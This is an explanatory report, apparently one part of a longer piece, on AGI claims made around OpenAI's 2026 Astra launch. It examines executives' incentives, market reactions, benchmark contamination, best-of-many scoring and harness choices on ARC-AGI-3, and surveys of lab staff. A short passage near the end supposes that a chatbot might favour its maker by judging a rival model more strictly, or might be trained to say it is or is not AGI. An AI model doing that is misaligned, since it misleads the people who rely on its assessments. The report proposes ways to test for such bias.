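Every row has an entry in the last column, but this is weak evidence for the sales explanation because AI companies release models so often. OpenAI released six of the listed models in 2025, and 275 of that year's 365 days fell within 30 days of one of those releases, so a remark made on a random day had a 75% chance of coming that close to a launch. The company is also raising money much of the time. Information Age reported in September 2026 that OpenAI, by then valued at more than $852 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public.

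### The retreat of August 2025

In early 2025, people in the AI industry talked freely about AGI. Goldman (2025) recalls in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* that OpenAI's head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas". In April, Schmidt predicted AGI within three to five years.

GPT-5 came out on 7 August, and people who had expected a breakthrough found a modest improvement. When CNBC asked Altman about the model that week, he said AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio (2025). Schmidt urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, and David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, both called AGI "overhyped".

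Some of the people Goldman interviewed thought this was strategic. Max Tegmark, who runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, said that Altman wanted to avoid regulation and that companies would find it smarter to discuss AGI privately with investors. He offered no evidence of Altman's motives. A simpler explanation is that GPT-5 had disappointed people, so talk of AGI had started to sound silly.

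Altman had also criticised the term before GPT-5. In January 2025, around the time he said OpenAI knew how to build AGI, he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", as Kahn reports. Before that, he had guessed that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less", according to Heath in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*. By late September 2025 his forecasts were bolder. He predicted that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030, and his rivals predicted it would happen even sooner, according to *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

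Altman has dismissed the term "AGI" close to two of OpenAI's own launches. He called it "not a super useful term" in the week OpenAI launched GPT-5, and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast that Sources' *Trailer* dates to 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI launched Astra. These dates don't fit well with Gizmodo's suggestion that Altman dismissed the term when OpenAI needed to play down its competitors' progress, and that OpenAI found it useful again once it had its own progress to promote.

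### Huang's three statements

Huang's March claim rested on the billion-dollar-company definition, which Lex Fridman supplied in their interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*). Fridman called the definition "ridiculous" and asked whether AI was 5, 10, 15 or 20 years from meeting it. "I think it's now," Huang replied. He imagined an AI agent creating a simple app that a few billion people pay 50 cents to use before it goes out of business.

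This is an odd test of general intelligence, because a program could pass it with one lucky app, while most educated adults would fail. After giving his answer, Huang reassured listeners about their jobs, predicting that Nvidia would employ more software engineers. He didn't use the answer to promote a new model.

On 26 August Nvidia announced quarterly revenue of $96.2 billion, up 106% from a year earlier (NVIDIA, 2026). On the earnings call that day, Ben Reitzes of Melius Research told Huang that OpenAI thought it could reach AGI by the end of the year, and asked how that would affect demand for chips (NVIDIA, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). The question gave Huang an ideal opportunity to use AGI to promote chip sales.

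Huang said that demand would accelerate mainly because companies would run huge numbers of AI agents around the clock. He conceded that AI had already achieved AGI "for many tasks", then called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point". He thought it mattered more that AI was doing useful work and that more computing power would bring AI companies more profit, so his case for buying chips didn't depend on AGI.

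He also told the analysts that Nvidia was forecasting 70% growth for the next year and couldn't get enough supplies to grow faster. Nvidia could already sell everything it could make, so declaring AGI would have added little to its sales in the short run. But Nvidia and its suppliers make commitments years ahead, so a declaration could help them by convincing people that demand will last. Nvidia's investment in OpenAI might also be worth more if investors thought OpenAI had built AGI.

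Eleven days after the call, Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived. This time he didn't mention billion-dollar companies. He mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips behind Astra and 400,000 more "coming online next". The Next Web points out that Nvidia has yet to book the revenue from those 400,000 chips. It also reports that the post had more than 10 million views by the next morning. According to Roytburg, Huang had deleted an earlier version in which he wrote 300,000 chips instead of 100,000.

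TechSpot (2026) describes Huang as sounding like he was trying to sell chips in both March and September. This is more convincing for September, when he brought up chips himself, than for March, when he was answering a question about start-ups. He didn't exactly contradict himself, since he said on all three occasions that AGI existed in some sense. He emphasized this most when a customer had just launched a model trained on his chips, which was also when he had the strongest model to cite as evidence.

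### What OpenAI declared when it launched Astra

Brockman presented the arrival of AGI as his own opinion. The AGI Society quotes him as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The Next Web reports that at the press briefing on 3 September, he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. He predicted that people would eventually date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and said "it might be about this model".

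OpenAI was more cautious in its written announcement. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, the version on the company's forum, lists the tests on which Astra set records. It mentions AGI only in a phrase from OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Brockman didn't say yes when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Two days earlier, Altman had said that such a declaration would have no significance, though he also thought AGI was "close, at least".

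OpenAI did not formally declare AGI. It is hard to say what a formal declaration would involve, now that its contract with Microsoft no longer appears to provide for one.

This distinction probably meant little to the public. When a company's president speaks at its press briefing, most people assume he speaks for the company. Axios attributed "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI in its headline. OpenAI therefore got the publicity of an AGI claim without having to defend one. That may have been deliberate, or Brockman may simply have been more convinced than his colleagues. Walsh agreed with Altman that AGI is a marketing term, but told Information Age that it is "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needs to achieve AGI to keep raising money.

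### How share prices moved

US markets were closed for the weekend and Labor Day when Huang posted, so American investors couldn't respond until Tuesday 8 September. That day CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15% and SoftBank rose 2%, while Nvidia fell 2%, according to Roytburg. Nvidia also fell 0.3% after Huang's claim in March.

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the market was responding, but in the share prices of the companies that depend most on OpenAI. With Astra, OpenAI had the leading model for the first time in about a year. Luria thought Nvidia was "too big to grow" and that traders sell its shares to bet on companies like CoreWeave.

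Luria's explanation is plausible, but it concerns how good Astra was compared with its rivals, not whether it was AGI. Investors had already had all of Friday to react to the launch and Brockman's remarks. Anthropic, Google and Meta had announced updates to their own models that week, and worries about CoreWeave's debt had depressed its shares for months. These other factors make it impossible to isolate the effect of Huang's post from one day's prices.

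Roytburg concludes that investors either didn't believe Huang or had already priced AGI in. They may also have expected him to make such a claim regardless of what Astra could do. We can't infer his motive from any of these explanations, because promotion can fail to raise a share price and an honest scientific result can raise one. Huang may also have been addressing people other than Nvidia's shareholders, such as its customers or future buyers of OpenAI's shares.

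The prices are more useful for judging the narrower accusation that Huang's claims made money by pushing up Nvidia's shares. They don't support it, because the shares fell both times. The shares might have fallen further if he had said nothing, but two cases are too few to tell. If AGI claims rarely move Nvidia's share price, Huang has less reason to use them to raise it.

### Why some economists look at interest rates instead

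Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that share prices are a poor guide to whether investors expect AGI because they reflect too many things. The two leading AI companies were still private. Competition might also keep AI companies' profits low, as it has for Uber and Lyft, even if the technology transforms the economy. Halperin prefers real interest rates (rates after inflation), which investors can observe in the yields on TIPS, US government bonds that protect against inflation.

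People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher rate. People who think they may not survive also have less reason to save. Economists often summarise this roughly as:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly chance of an extreme outcome − an allowance for uncertainty

γ measures how much less people value extra money as they get richer. An extreme outcome is one that would make savings worthless, such as human extinction or abundance so complete that nobody needs money. The allowance for uncertainty reflects people's tendency to save more when they are unsure about the future.

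Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one percentage point to real rates, which corresponds to γ = 1. If investors believed forecasts of 10% annual growth, real rates would be near 10%, but they are far lower. Halperin says they have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but that Astra added little. Higher rates also make future profits worth less today, so the arrival of AGI could in theory lower Nvidia's share price.

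Andrews and Farboodi tracked US government bond yields from 30 trading days before major AI model releases to 30 trading days after. They used 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Many of these periods overlapped, so they used a regression to estimate the typical change on each day relative to a release, then added the daily changes together. They compared the result with 5,000 sets of random dates, each with as many dates in each year as there were actual releases.

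Long-term bond yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. For some bonds, the average drop was more than a tenth of a percentage point. With a correction for testing many kinds of bond, chance would produce a result this extreme about 4% of the time over the 15 trading days either side of a release, and 13% of the time over the full 30 days, so the longer-lasting effect is less certain.

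They then sorted the releases using forecasts from the website Metaculus. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier after 17 of the releases and later after the other 13. Yields fell by a statistically significant amount only around the 17 that seemed to be good news for AI progress.

Halperin told Roytburg that falling yields suggest the market "on average has been disappointed". It would be strange for disappointment to cluster around good news unless investors had expected even better. Andrews and Farboodi don't settle on a cause. With γ = 2, their simplest model implies that an average release lowered either expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points.

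But bond yields could also fall when investors become more optimistic about AI, because the gains might go to wealthy people who save much of their income, or might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, by Kung and Paron, also questions the pessimistic interpretation.

The overall pattern depends on which models researchers count. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) confirmed that yields fell around the release of proprietary models. But yields rose by about a tenth of a point around the release of models that anyone could download, and the combined effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

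These studies measure reactions to models, not to claims about them. The releases that Andrews and Farboodi examined also came before Huang and Brockman said AGI had arrived. The results suggest that investors take powerful AI seriously, but they do not show that investors believe executives who announce AGI.

### Separating a launch from a better model

At a launch, an executive usually has both a product to sell and a better model to judge, so either could explain an AGI claim made then. Launches in which people saw little improvement are more informative.

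The GPT-5 launch comes closest to testing whether having something to sell is enough to produce an AGI claim, and Altman played the term down that week. He had also been restrained about GPT-4 in March 2023, although that model was a large improvement. Both cases count against the idea that launches alone produce AGI claims. However, sellers also have reason to avoid claims that customers would find ridiculous, and the AGI clause gave OpenAI another reason to be careful on both occasions.

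Claims about a competitor's model would be better evidence, because the speaker would be promoting someone else's product. The 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig partly qualifies, since it gave credit to ChatGPT as well as Google's Bard. Huang's praise for Astra doesn't qualify, because Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry. "We're delighted by any model succeeding," he told analysts on Nvidia's August call.

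If Luria is right, a competitor had the best model for about a year before Astra, so OpenAI's executives had an opportunity to say that a competitor had reached AGI. In the table, they never do. Altman said that "we" had built AGI. Brockman thought OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI while a competitor was ahead, and declared AGI once OpenAI had regained the lead.

This looks like self-interest, but Brockman could have been applying a consistent standard that only Astra met. In April he had said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that text models were "going to go to AGI" and that much better ones were coming that year. An interviewer could test his standard by asking which of the abilities that, in his view, made Astra AGI were missing from the best competing model.

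A fuller study would have to include interviews that never made the news. Executives probably give more interviews around launches, and journalists probably ask more about AGI then, so claims would cluster around launches even if an executive gave the same answer all year. Researchers could correct for this by measuring the share of times executives say yes when asked whether AGI has arrived, instead of counting claims per month.

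They could also ask about the same model again later. Astra didn't become less capable once the publicity died down. If an executive calls a model AGI in launch week but not six months later, without having changed definitions or learned of new flaws, they were probably responding to the launch. The claim is probably sincere if they still make it after a competitor has released something better.

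## How training and testing choices produce the evidence for AGI claims

Astra's test scores were the most concrete evidence behind the September 2026 claims. OpenAI chose what Astra trained on, which results to put in its launch post and, for many of the tests, how to run them. Such choices can change a score by more than the gap between two rival models.

### How a test becomes a target

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. It works a little like a vocabulary quiz, where fifty well-chosen words can show roughly how many words a person knows, unless the person has studied those fifty. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

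This can happen without anyone cheating, as it did with ARC-AGI-1, the first of Chollet's tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test gained prestige because AI was bad at it. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. That year, Chollet and Mike Knoop launched a competition with more than $1 million in prizes.

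OpenAI used training puzzles published by ARC Prize to train its o3 model, which in December 2024 scored 75.7% on puzzles that ARC Prize had kept back. Chollet called this a "surprising and important" increase in ability (quoted in Willison, 2024). During 2025 four leading labs reported ARC scores in the documents they published with new models, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The last step is to offer a score as evidence of general ability, as Forrester did when it cited Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in declaring that AGI was here.

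A higher score does not always mean a more capable model. The model may have seen the answers or practised on similar tasks during training. The lab may also have picked the best of many attempts, or changed the harness, which is the software that runs the model during the test.

### Leaked answers

A model that saw a test's answers during training can repeat them without being able to solve the problems, which inflates its score. One way to check for this is to test the model on new questions. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because the models might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on that version and Sol scored 5.5%.

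The newer flaws may have been harder to exploit, so leaks may not explain the whole drop. But anyone who saw only the first pair of scores would have thought Sol was much closer to Astra than it was.

OpenAI had the right to see the answers to FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. When OpenAI unveiled o3, it announced a score of just over 25% on the benchmark. Earlier models had scored less than 2%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had apparently told Epoch AI to keep the funding quiet until the o3 announcement. A contractor for Epoch AI complained that the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about it.

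Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them and can see the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI holds back. In a reply to the post that raised the issue, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI conceded that it should have insisted on being open with contributors, and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

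There is no evidence that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders can't check a verbal promise. A company can also benefit from seeing a test even if it doesn't train on it, for instance by releasing whichever version of a model scores best. The problems that Epoch AI holds back are a better safeguard, because a model that had only learned the other problems would do much worse on the ones held back.

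These doubts matter less for Astra than they did for o3, because the evidence for Astra includes a new mathematical result, which could not have been leaked. Besides scoring 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best previous figure was 240.

### Training on similar tasks

A lab can prepare a model for a test without seeing the questions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the newest ARC test, describes how. The lab asks a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them. A program checks the solutions, and the lab trains the model on the reasoning that worked, then repeats the process. After millions of such puzzles, the hidden ones differ little from those the model has trained on.

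ARC Prize believes that this happened to its first two tests, whether or not the labs intended it. Its evidence comes from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 on a prompt that contained grids of plain numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours that ARC puzzles give those numbers. Gemini's training data therefore almost certainly included ARC material, but this doesn't show that Google trained it on invented lookalikes. The public puzzles had been online since 2019, and Gemini could have learned the colours from them.

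Unlike a leak, this kind of practice does teach a model something, though what it learns may not carry over to other tasks. The Tiny Recursive Model has only 7 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by current standards. After training on ARC-style puzzles, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). That is far above the score of GPT-4o, which could converse about almost anything. The small model had learned to solve the puzzles, but it can't do anything else. A 45% score from a chatbot would be better evidence of general ability only if the chatbot hadn't also trained on similar puzzles.

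If a test consists of work that customers want done, training on more of that work is ordinary product development. A model trained on a million programming tasks will probably be better at programming. The score becomes misleading when someone uses it as evidence of the model's ability in law or nursing.

### Picking the best of many attempts

*Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) recounts how the Chinese technology company Baidu cheated on ImageNet, a popular image-recognition benchmark, in 2015 so that it could make exaggerated claims in its marketing. The rules allowed two submissions a week to the server that scored entries. Baidu's team made at least 200 in under six months, using about 30 accounts. With that many tries, a team can keep whatever happens to score well, even without seeing the answers.

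Part of the gain from submitting several versions of a model and keeping the best score is luck. Suppose a lab submits ten identical copies of a model, and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of about 10 points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high, even though the copies are equally good.

Singh and colleagues looked for this effect on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site rates each model with a statistical estimate of its strength, based on which models it beat and lost to. The researchers combined records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers, and found that developers could test unreleased versions privately, then publish only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released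 Llama 4. Google tested ten in the first three months of 2025, and academic labs tested none.

To measure the benefit of testing many versions of a model, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small model. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them, even though a 17-point gap means winning only about 52% of votes. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the gain from testing many versions, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

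LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the size of the simulated gain came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. It estimated the real benefit at about 11 points after 50 private tests, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in. It also said that any developer could test privately, under a policy it had published in March 2024, and that the two identical copies had scored within the margin of error of each other.

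LMArena is right about the margin of error, but a developer who can publish the luckier result can turn that error into a higher rank. LMArena's better argument is that a large gain requires versions that really differ, in which case the developer has found one that voters prefer. But voters may prefer it for reasons other than intelligence. For example, Meta's entry for Llama 4 was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement from the site's operators quoted by Willison (2025), and it differed from the model Meta gave the public. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" Llama 4's benchmark results.

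Singh and colleagues also measured what developers could gain by training on visitors' questions. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data did little to improve its performance on other tasks. LMArena objects that an AI model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters, but the test score still rose much faster than the model's general ability.

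Both sides had a stake in this argument. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained that the site showed its models too rarely, while LMArena needs people to trust its ratings. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still lets developers test several versions privately, but the site now marks the chosen version's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. This is a sensible remedy for luck, since a lucky run of early votes doesn't make later votes more favorable, but it doesn't prevent a developer from choosing the version that best suits Arena's voters.

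Astra's launch raised a similar suspicion about reruns. Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that several scores had changed within hours. Astra's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, then went back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Two other scores for Anthropic's models went up.

OpenAI told Forlini that most results vary by a few percentage points from run to run, and that it had made corrections to give its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, said that labs can quickly rerun tests under different conditions to get better numbers, a practice called "benchmaxxing". Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wanted labs to explain what they had changed. OpenAI undid some of the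 most flattering changes within about a day, which suggests they were more likely rushed than planned. Outsiders would need to know how many times OpenAI ran each test to be sure.

### Why Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The largest difference came from the harness. ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games, of which ARC Prize has made 25 public, and in March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%. The score isn't the share of games that a model wins. For each level that it completes, the basic formula is:

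level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

A model that completes a level in twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and a model can earn a small bonus by beating the baseline. A score of 62.7% could therefore come from failing some levels, or from completing all of them with about 26% more moves than the baseline.

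That baseline is also higher than an average person's score, because it comes only from people who finished the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra's lower score may already have been better than an average person's, although it came from different games.

ARC Prize ran Astra on 55 hidden games at six levels of reasoning effort, with each harness:

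| Reasoning effort | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

When Sol scored only 7.8% in July, OpenAI found that two settings in ARC Prize's harness were lowering its score. The harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move, leaving it only its past moves and some brief notes, so it had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text.

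Astra's results suggest that memory was its main problem too. With OpenAI's settings, the amount of reasoning barely affected Astra's performance, but with the standard harness, Astra did better with reasoning off than on low. This may be because, without private reasoning, Astra did more of its reasoning in its visible notes, which the standard harness preserves.

OpenAI also chose which effort setting to report. According to Forlini, the draft it sent to journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches the table's result at maximum effort. The published post used the 99.9% from high effort, with a note that OpenAI reports the best score at any effort. That choice added about one point, while the harness added 36 points at maximum effort.

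A table in OpenAI's launch post set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both measured with the standard harness. OpenAI disclosed only in a footnote that Astra had used different settings. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site had repeated the comparison without this caveat, and says that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Opus 5 might also have scored higher under other conditions, since The Next Web reports that it cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

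Even the test-maker's own summary page, ARC Prize's *Results*, lists only the higher of Astra's two scores.

ARC Prize defends the standard harness by arguing that every model should face the same conditions, and that a real AGI shouldn't need special help with a new task. It also has evidence that a harness can add human ingenuity to a model's results. Researchers it hired built harnesses after seeing three of the public games. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another public game, but left it at 0% on a different game. The 97.1% score reflects the researchers' strategy more than the model's ability.

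OpenAI's settings differ because nobody designed them for these games. Any developer who pays for access to the model can use them, and OpenAI uses them in its own products. Human testers could also remember their thinking from the previous move. Chollet largely accepted this argument, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings, as long as labs report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for both kinds of harness under separate labels.

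OpenAI's harness was legitimate, and the higher score is the better guide to what a customer can get from Astra. But OpenAI's comparison with older models was misleading, because it should have used the lower score.

Neither figure measures how well Astra would do at tasks unlike these games. In its footnote, OpenAI describes the settings but doesn't say whether Astra had been trained on similar games. ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones and bars companies from keeping the games it sends to their servers, though it admits that some could leak over time. By November, the best models from Google and Anthropic had also scored above 97%. The scores alone can't show whether AI in general had become much better at learning unfamiliar games or every leading lab had started preparing for this test.

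Test designers also make choices that affect the verdict. ARC-AGI-3 counts moves but not cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 a game before bonuses. People would still have been well ahead on a measure that included cost.

### What a chatbot's answer is worth

Instead of using benchmarks, some people ask the chatbot whether it is AGI. Its answer depends heavily on its training objective, meaning what the developer trained the model to do. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. They then adjust it by rewarding the kinds of answer they want, and they can add standing instructions that the user never sees.

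A developer could use any of these methods to make a chatbot say "I am AGI" or "I am not" without otherwise changing what it can do. The developer might prefer a denial if it was worried about regulators, or a yes if it was raising money. If the developer gave the question no thought, the answer would draw on what people wrote about AI before the model's training ended, most of which concerns older and weaker systems. If a chatbot would give the same answer whether or not it was AGI, the answer is not evidence either way.

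People have overinterpreted such conversations before. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, concluded that the company's LaMDA model was sentient, largely because of what it had told him about itself. Thais lists his conclusion among the claims about AI that won little support or that critics quickly debunked.

Developers can train models to describe themselves more accurately. OpenAI reports that Astra is about a third as likely as Sol to make inaccurate statements about its own capabilities. This figure seems to come from the hallucination test whose score changed during launch day. Reuel and Hardy complained that OpenAI's technical report on Astra doesn't even give the number of questions in the test. But even a very good result wouldn't make Astra an authority on whether it is AGI. Testers can check a claim like "I can open this file" by giving the model the file, but they have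 to choose a definition of AGI before they can mark "I am AGI" right or wrong.

A chatbot might also favour its maker, for example by applying a stricter definition to a rival's model. Researchers could test for this by giving chatbots from several companies the same definition and set of results, then swapping the names of the models. If a chatbot's verdict changed with the name, that would show the brand had influenced it. To learn about a model's abilities, it is more useful to ask it to predict which specific tasks it will complete, and then give it those tasks.

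## Whether engineers and researchers with a stake judge AI differently

The engineers and researchers who train a model are among the first to judge it, and many own shares in the company that sells it. The public mostly hears from their chief executives, so outsiders who want to know what the staff think have to rely on surveys, the few employees who speak up, and forecasts that can be checked later.

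### What lab staff can gain

About 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares to investors in October 2025, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 36氪. About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the other 525 made about $8.3 million on average. Only employees who had held their shares for two years could sell.

In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought roughly $7 billion of shares from current and former staff, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). The deal valued the company at $852 billion, up from $500 billion at the earlier sale, though $122 billion of the rise was new money that investors had put in that March. 李's *IPO前再套现*, which also counts a smaller sale in 2024, puts the total at more than $15 billion.

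Employees who own shares gain if the world comes to believe that their company has built AGI. But one engineer's post on X is unlikely to change what OpenAI is worth, so most staff earn almost nothing by publicly claiming that AGI has arrived. Their shares are more likely to affect what they want to be true. Someone with $10 million in OpenAI stock has a financial motive to believe good news about the next model, even if they never discuss it outside the office.

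Whether employees sell their shares is a clue to what they believe. A staff sale at Anthropic earlier in 2026 fell short of the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, and according to 金融界, some employees may have expected a better price after the company listed. That suggests they were sincerely optimistic about Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence of what they believed about AGI, since a company can become more valuable without building it, and employees may sell for unrelated reasons, such as buying a house.

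### What lab staff can say

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or reveal that they had made the promise. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign even though he thought he would lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the clause embarrassed him. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises.

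While those terms lasted, they distorted what outsiders could learn from former employees. Someone who had left could lose a fortune by saying that OpenAI exaggerated its progress, but not by saying that AGI was close. Even if former employees had been evenly divided, the public would have heard mostly from those who thought AGI was close. Nobody knows how many people kept quiet for this reason.

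A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking AI companies not to punish staff who raise concerns about risk. Since January 2026, a California law has protected some employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic dangers. The law does little for an engineer who thinks a launch post oversells a model, because overselling isn't a catastrophic danger and the evidence is usually confidential. Confidentiality also prevents enthusiasts from showing outsiders what an unreleased model has done.

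Companies review their researchers' papers too. Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics" and had told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in one paper. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months, largely to keep ideas from competitors. In December 2025, Wired reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI because he thought its economic research was turning into advocacy.

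None of these reports is about a paper on whether AGI had arrived, and secrecy can delay impressive results as well as embarrassing ones. But because labs choose which papers to release, those papers are a poor guide to what their researchers believe. Anonymous surveys are a better guide if enough of the relevant researchers answer them.

### What surveys find

The main surveys cover how fast AI will improve or how dangerous it will be, not whether AGI has arrived, so they can show only whether people with a stake are generally more bullish than others.

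*The AI expectations gap*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, compares the views of its staff with those of US adults. In August, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. But the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, and claims that AGI has arrived are about the present. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of working at Anthropic, because the staff know about and use AI far more than the average American. Computer scientists at universities would have been a better comparison group.

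*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed several kinds of expert between October 2025 and February 2026, asking how likely they thought scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches their cost and reliability. Many would call that AGI, though the scenario is stricter than some definitions because it requires robots that can help in any home or factory.

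Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) answered the same question in February 2026. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues set up this regular survey to collect forecasts precise enough to check later (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The table gives each group's median probability of rapid progress, with the number of people in brackets.

| Group | Karger and colleagues | LEAP, February 2026 |
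|---|---|---|
| AI company staff and AI policy researchers | 15% (52) | 23% (126) |
| Economists | 10% (69) | 20% (54) |
| Computer scientists | Not surveyed | 15% (51) |
| Superforecasters | 10% (38) | 15% (55) |
| US public | 19% (401) | 20% (706) |

The group that includes AI company staff gave rapid progress a probability only three to five percentage points higher than the economists did. Members of the public, who don't hold shares in OpenAI, gave it a higher probability than the AI group in one survey and a slightly lower one in the other. Answers varied more within each group than between groups. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the middle half of the AI group's answers ranged from 5% to 20%.

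That AI group combines 27 company employees with 25 policy researchers, most of them at think tanks. If the employees were very bullish and the policy researchers were not, the combined figure would hide the difference. The employees who took part may also be unusual. The survey team drew up about 2,200 invitations to industry staff, before removing duplicates, and 30 people finished. The survey took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour, which would be little incentive for someone who had just sold $8 million of shares.

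The gap was larger when Karger and colleagues asked how rapid AI progress would affect the economy. The AI group's median forecast for annual US growth in the late 2040s was 5.3%, against 3.5% for the economists. Private knowledge of unreleased models can't easily explain this, since everyone was asked to imagine the same technology. AI staff may overrate the importance of what they build. But the economists know more about how slowly factories, hospitals and governments adopt new technology, so their forecast may be more accurate.

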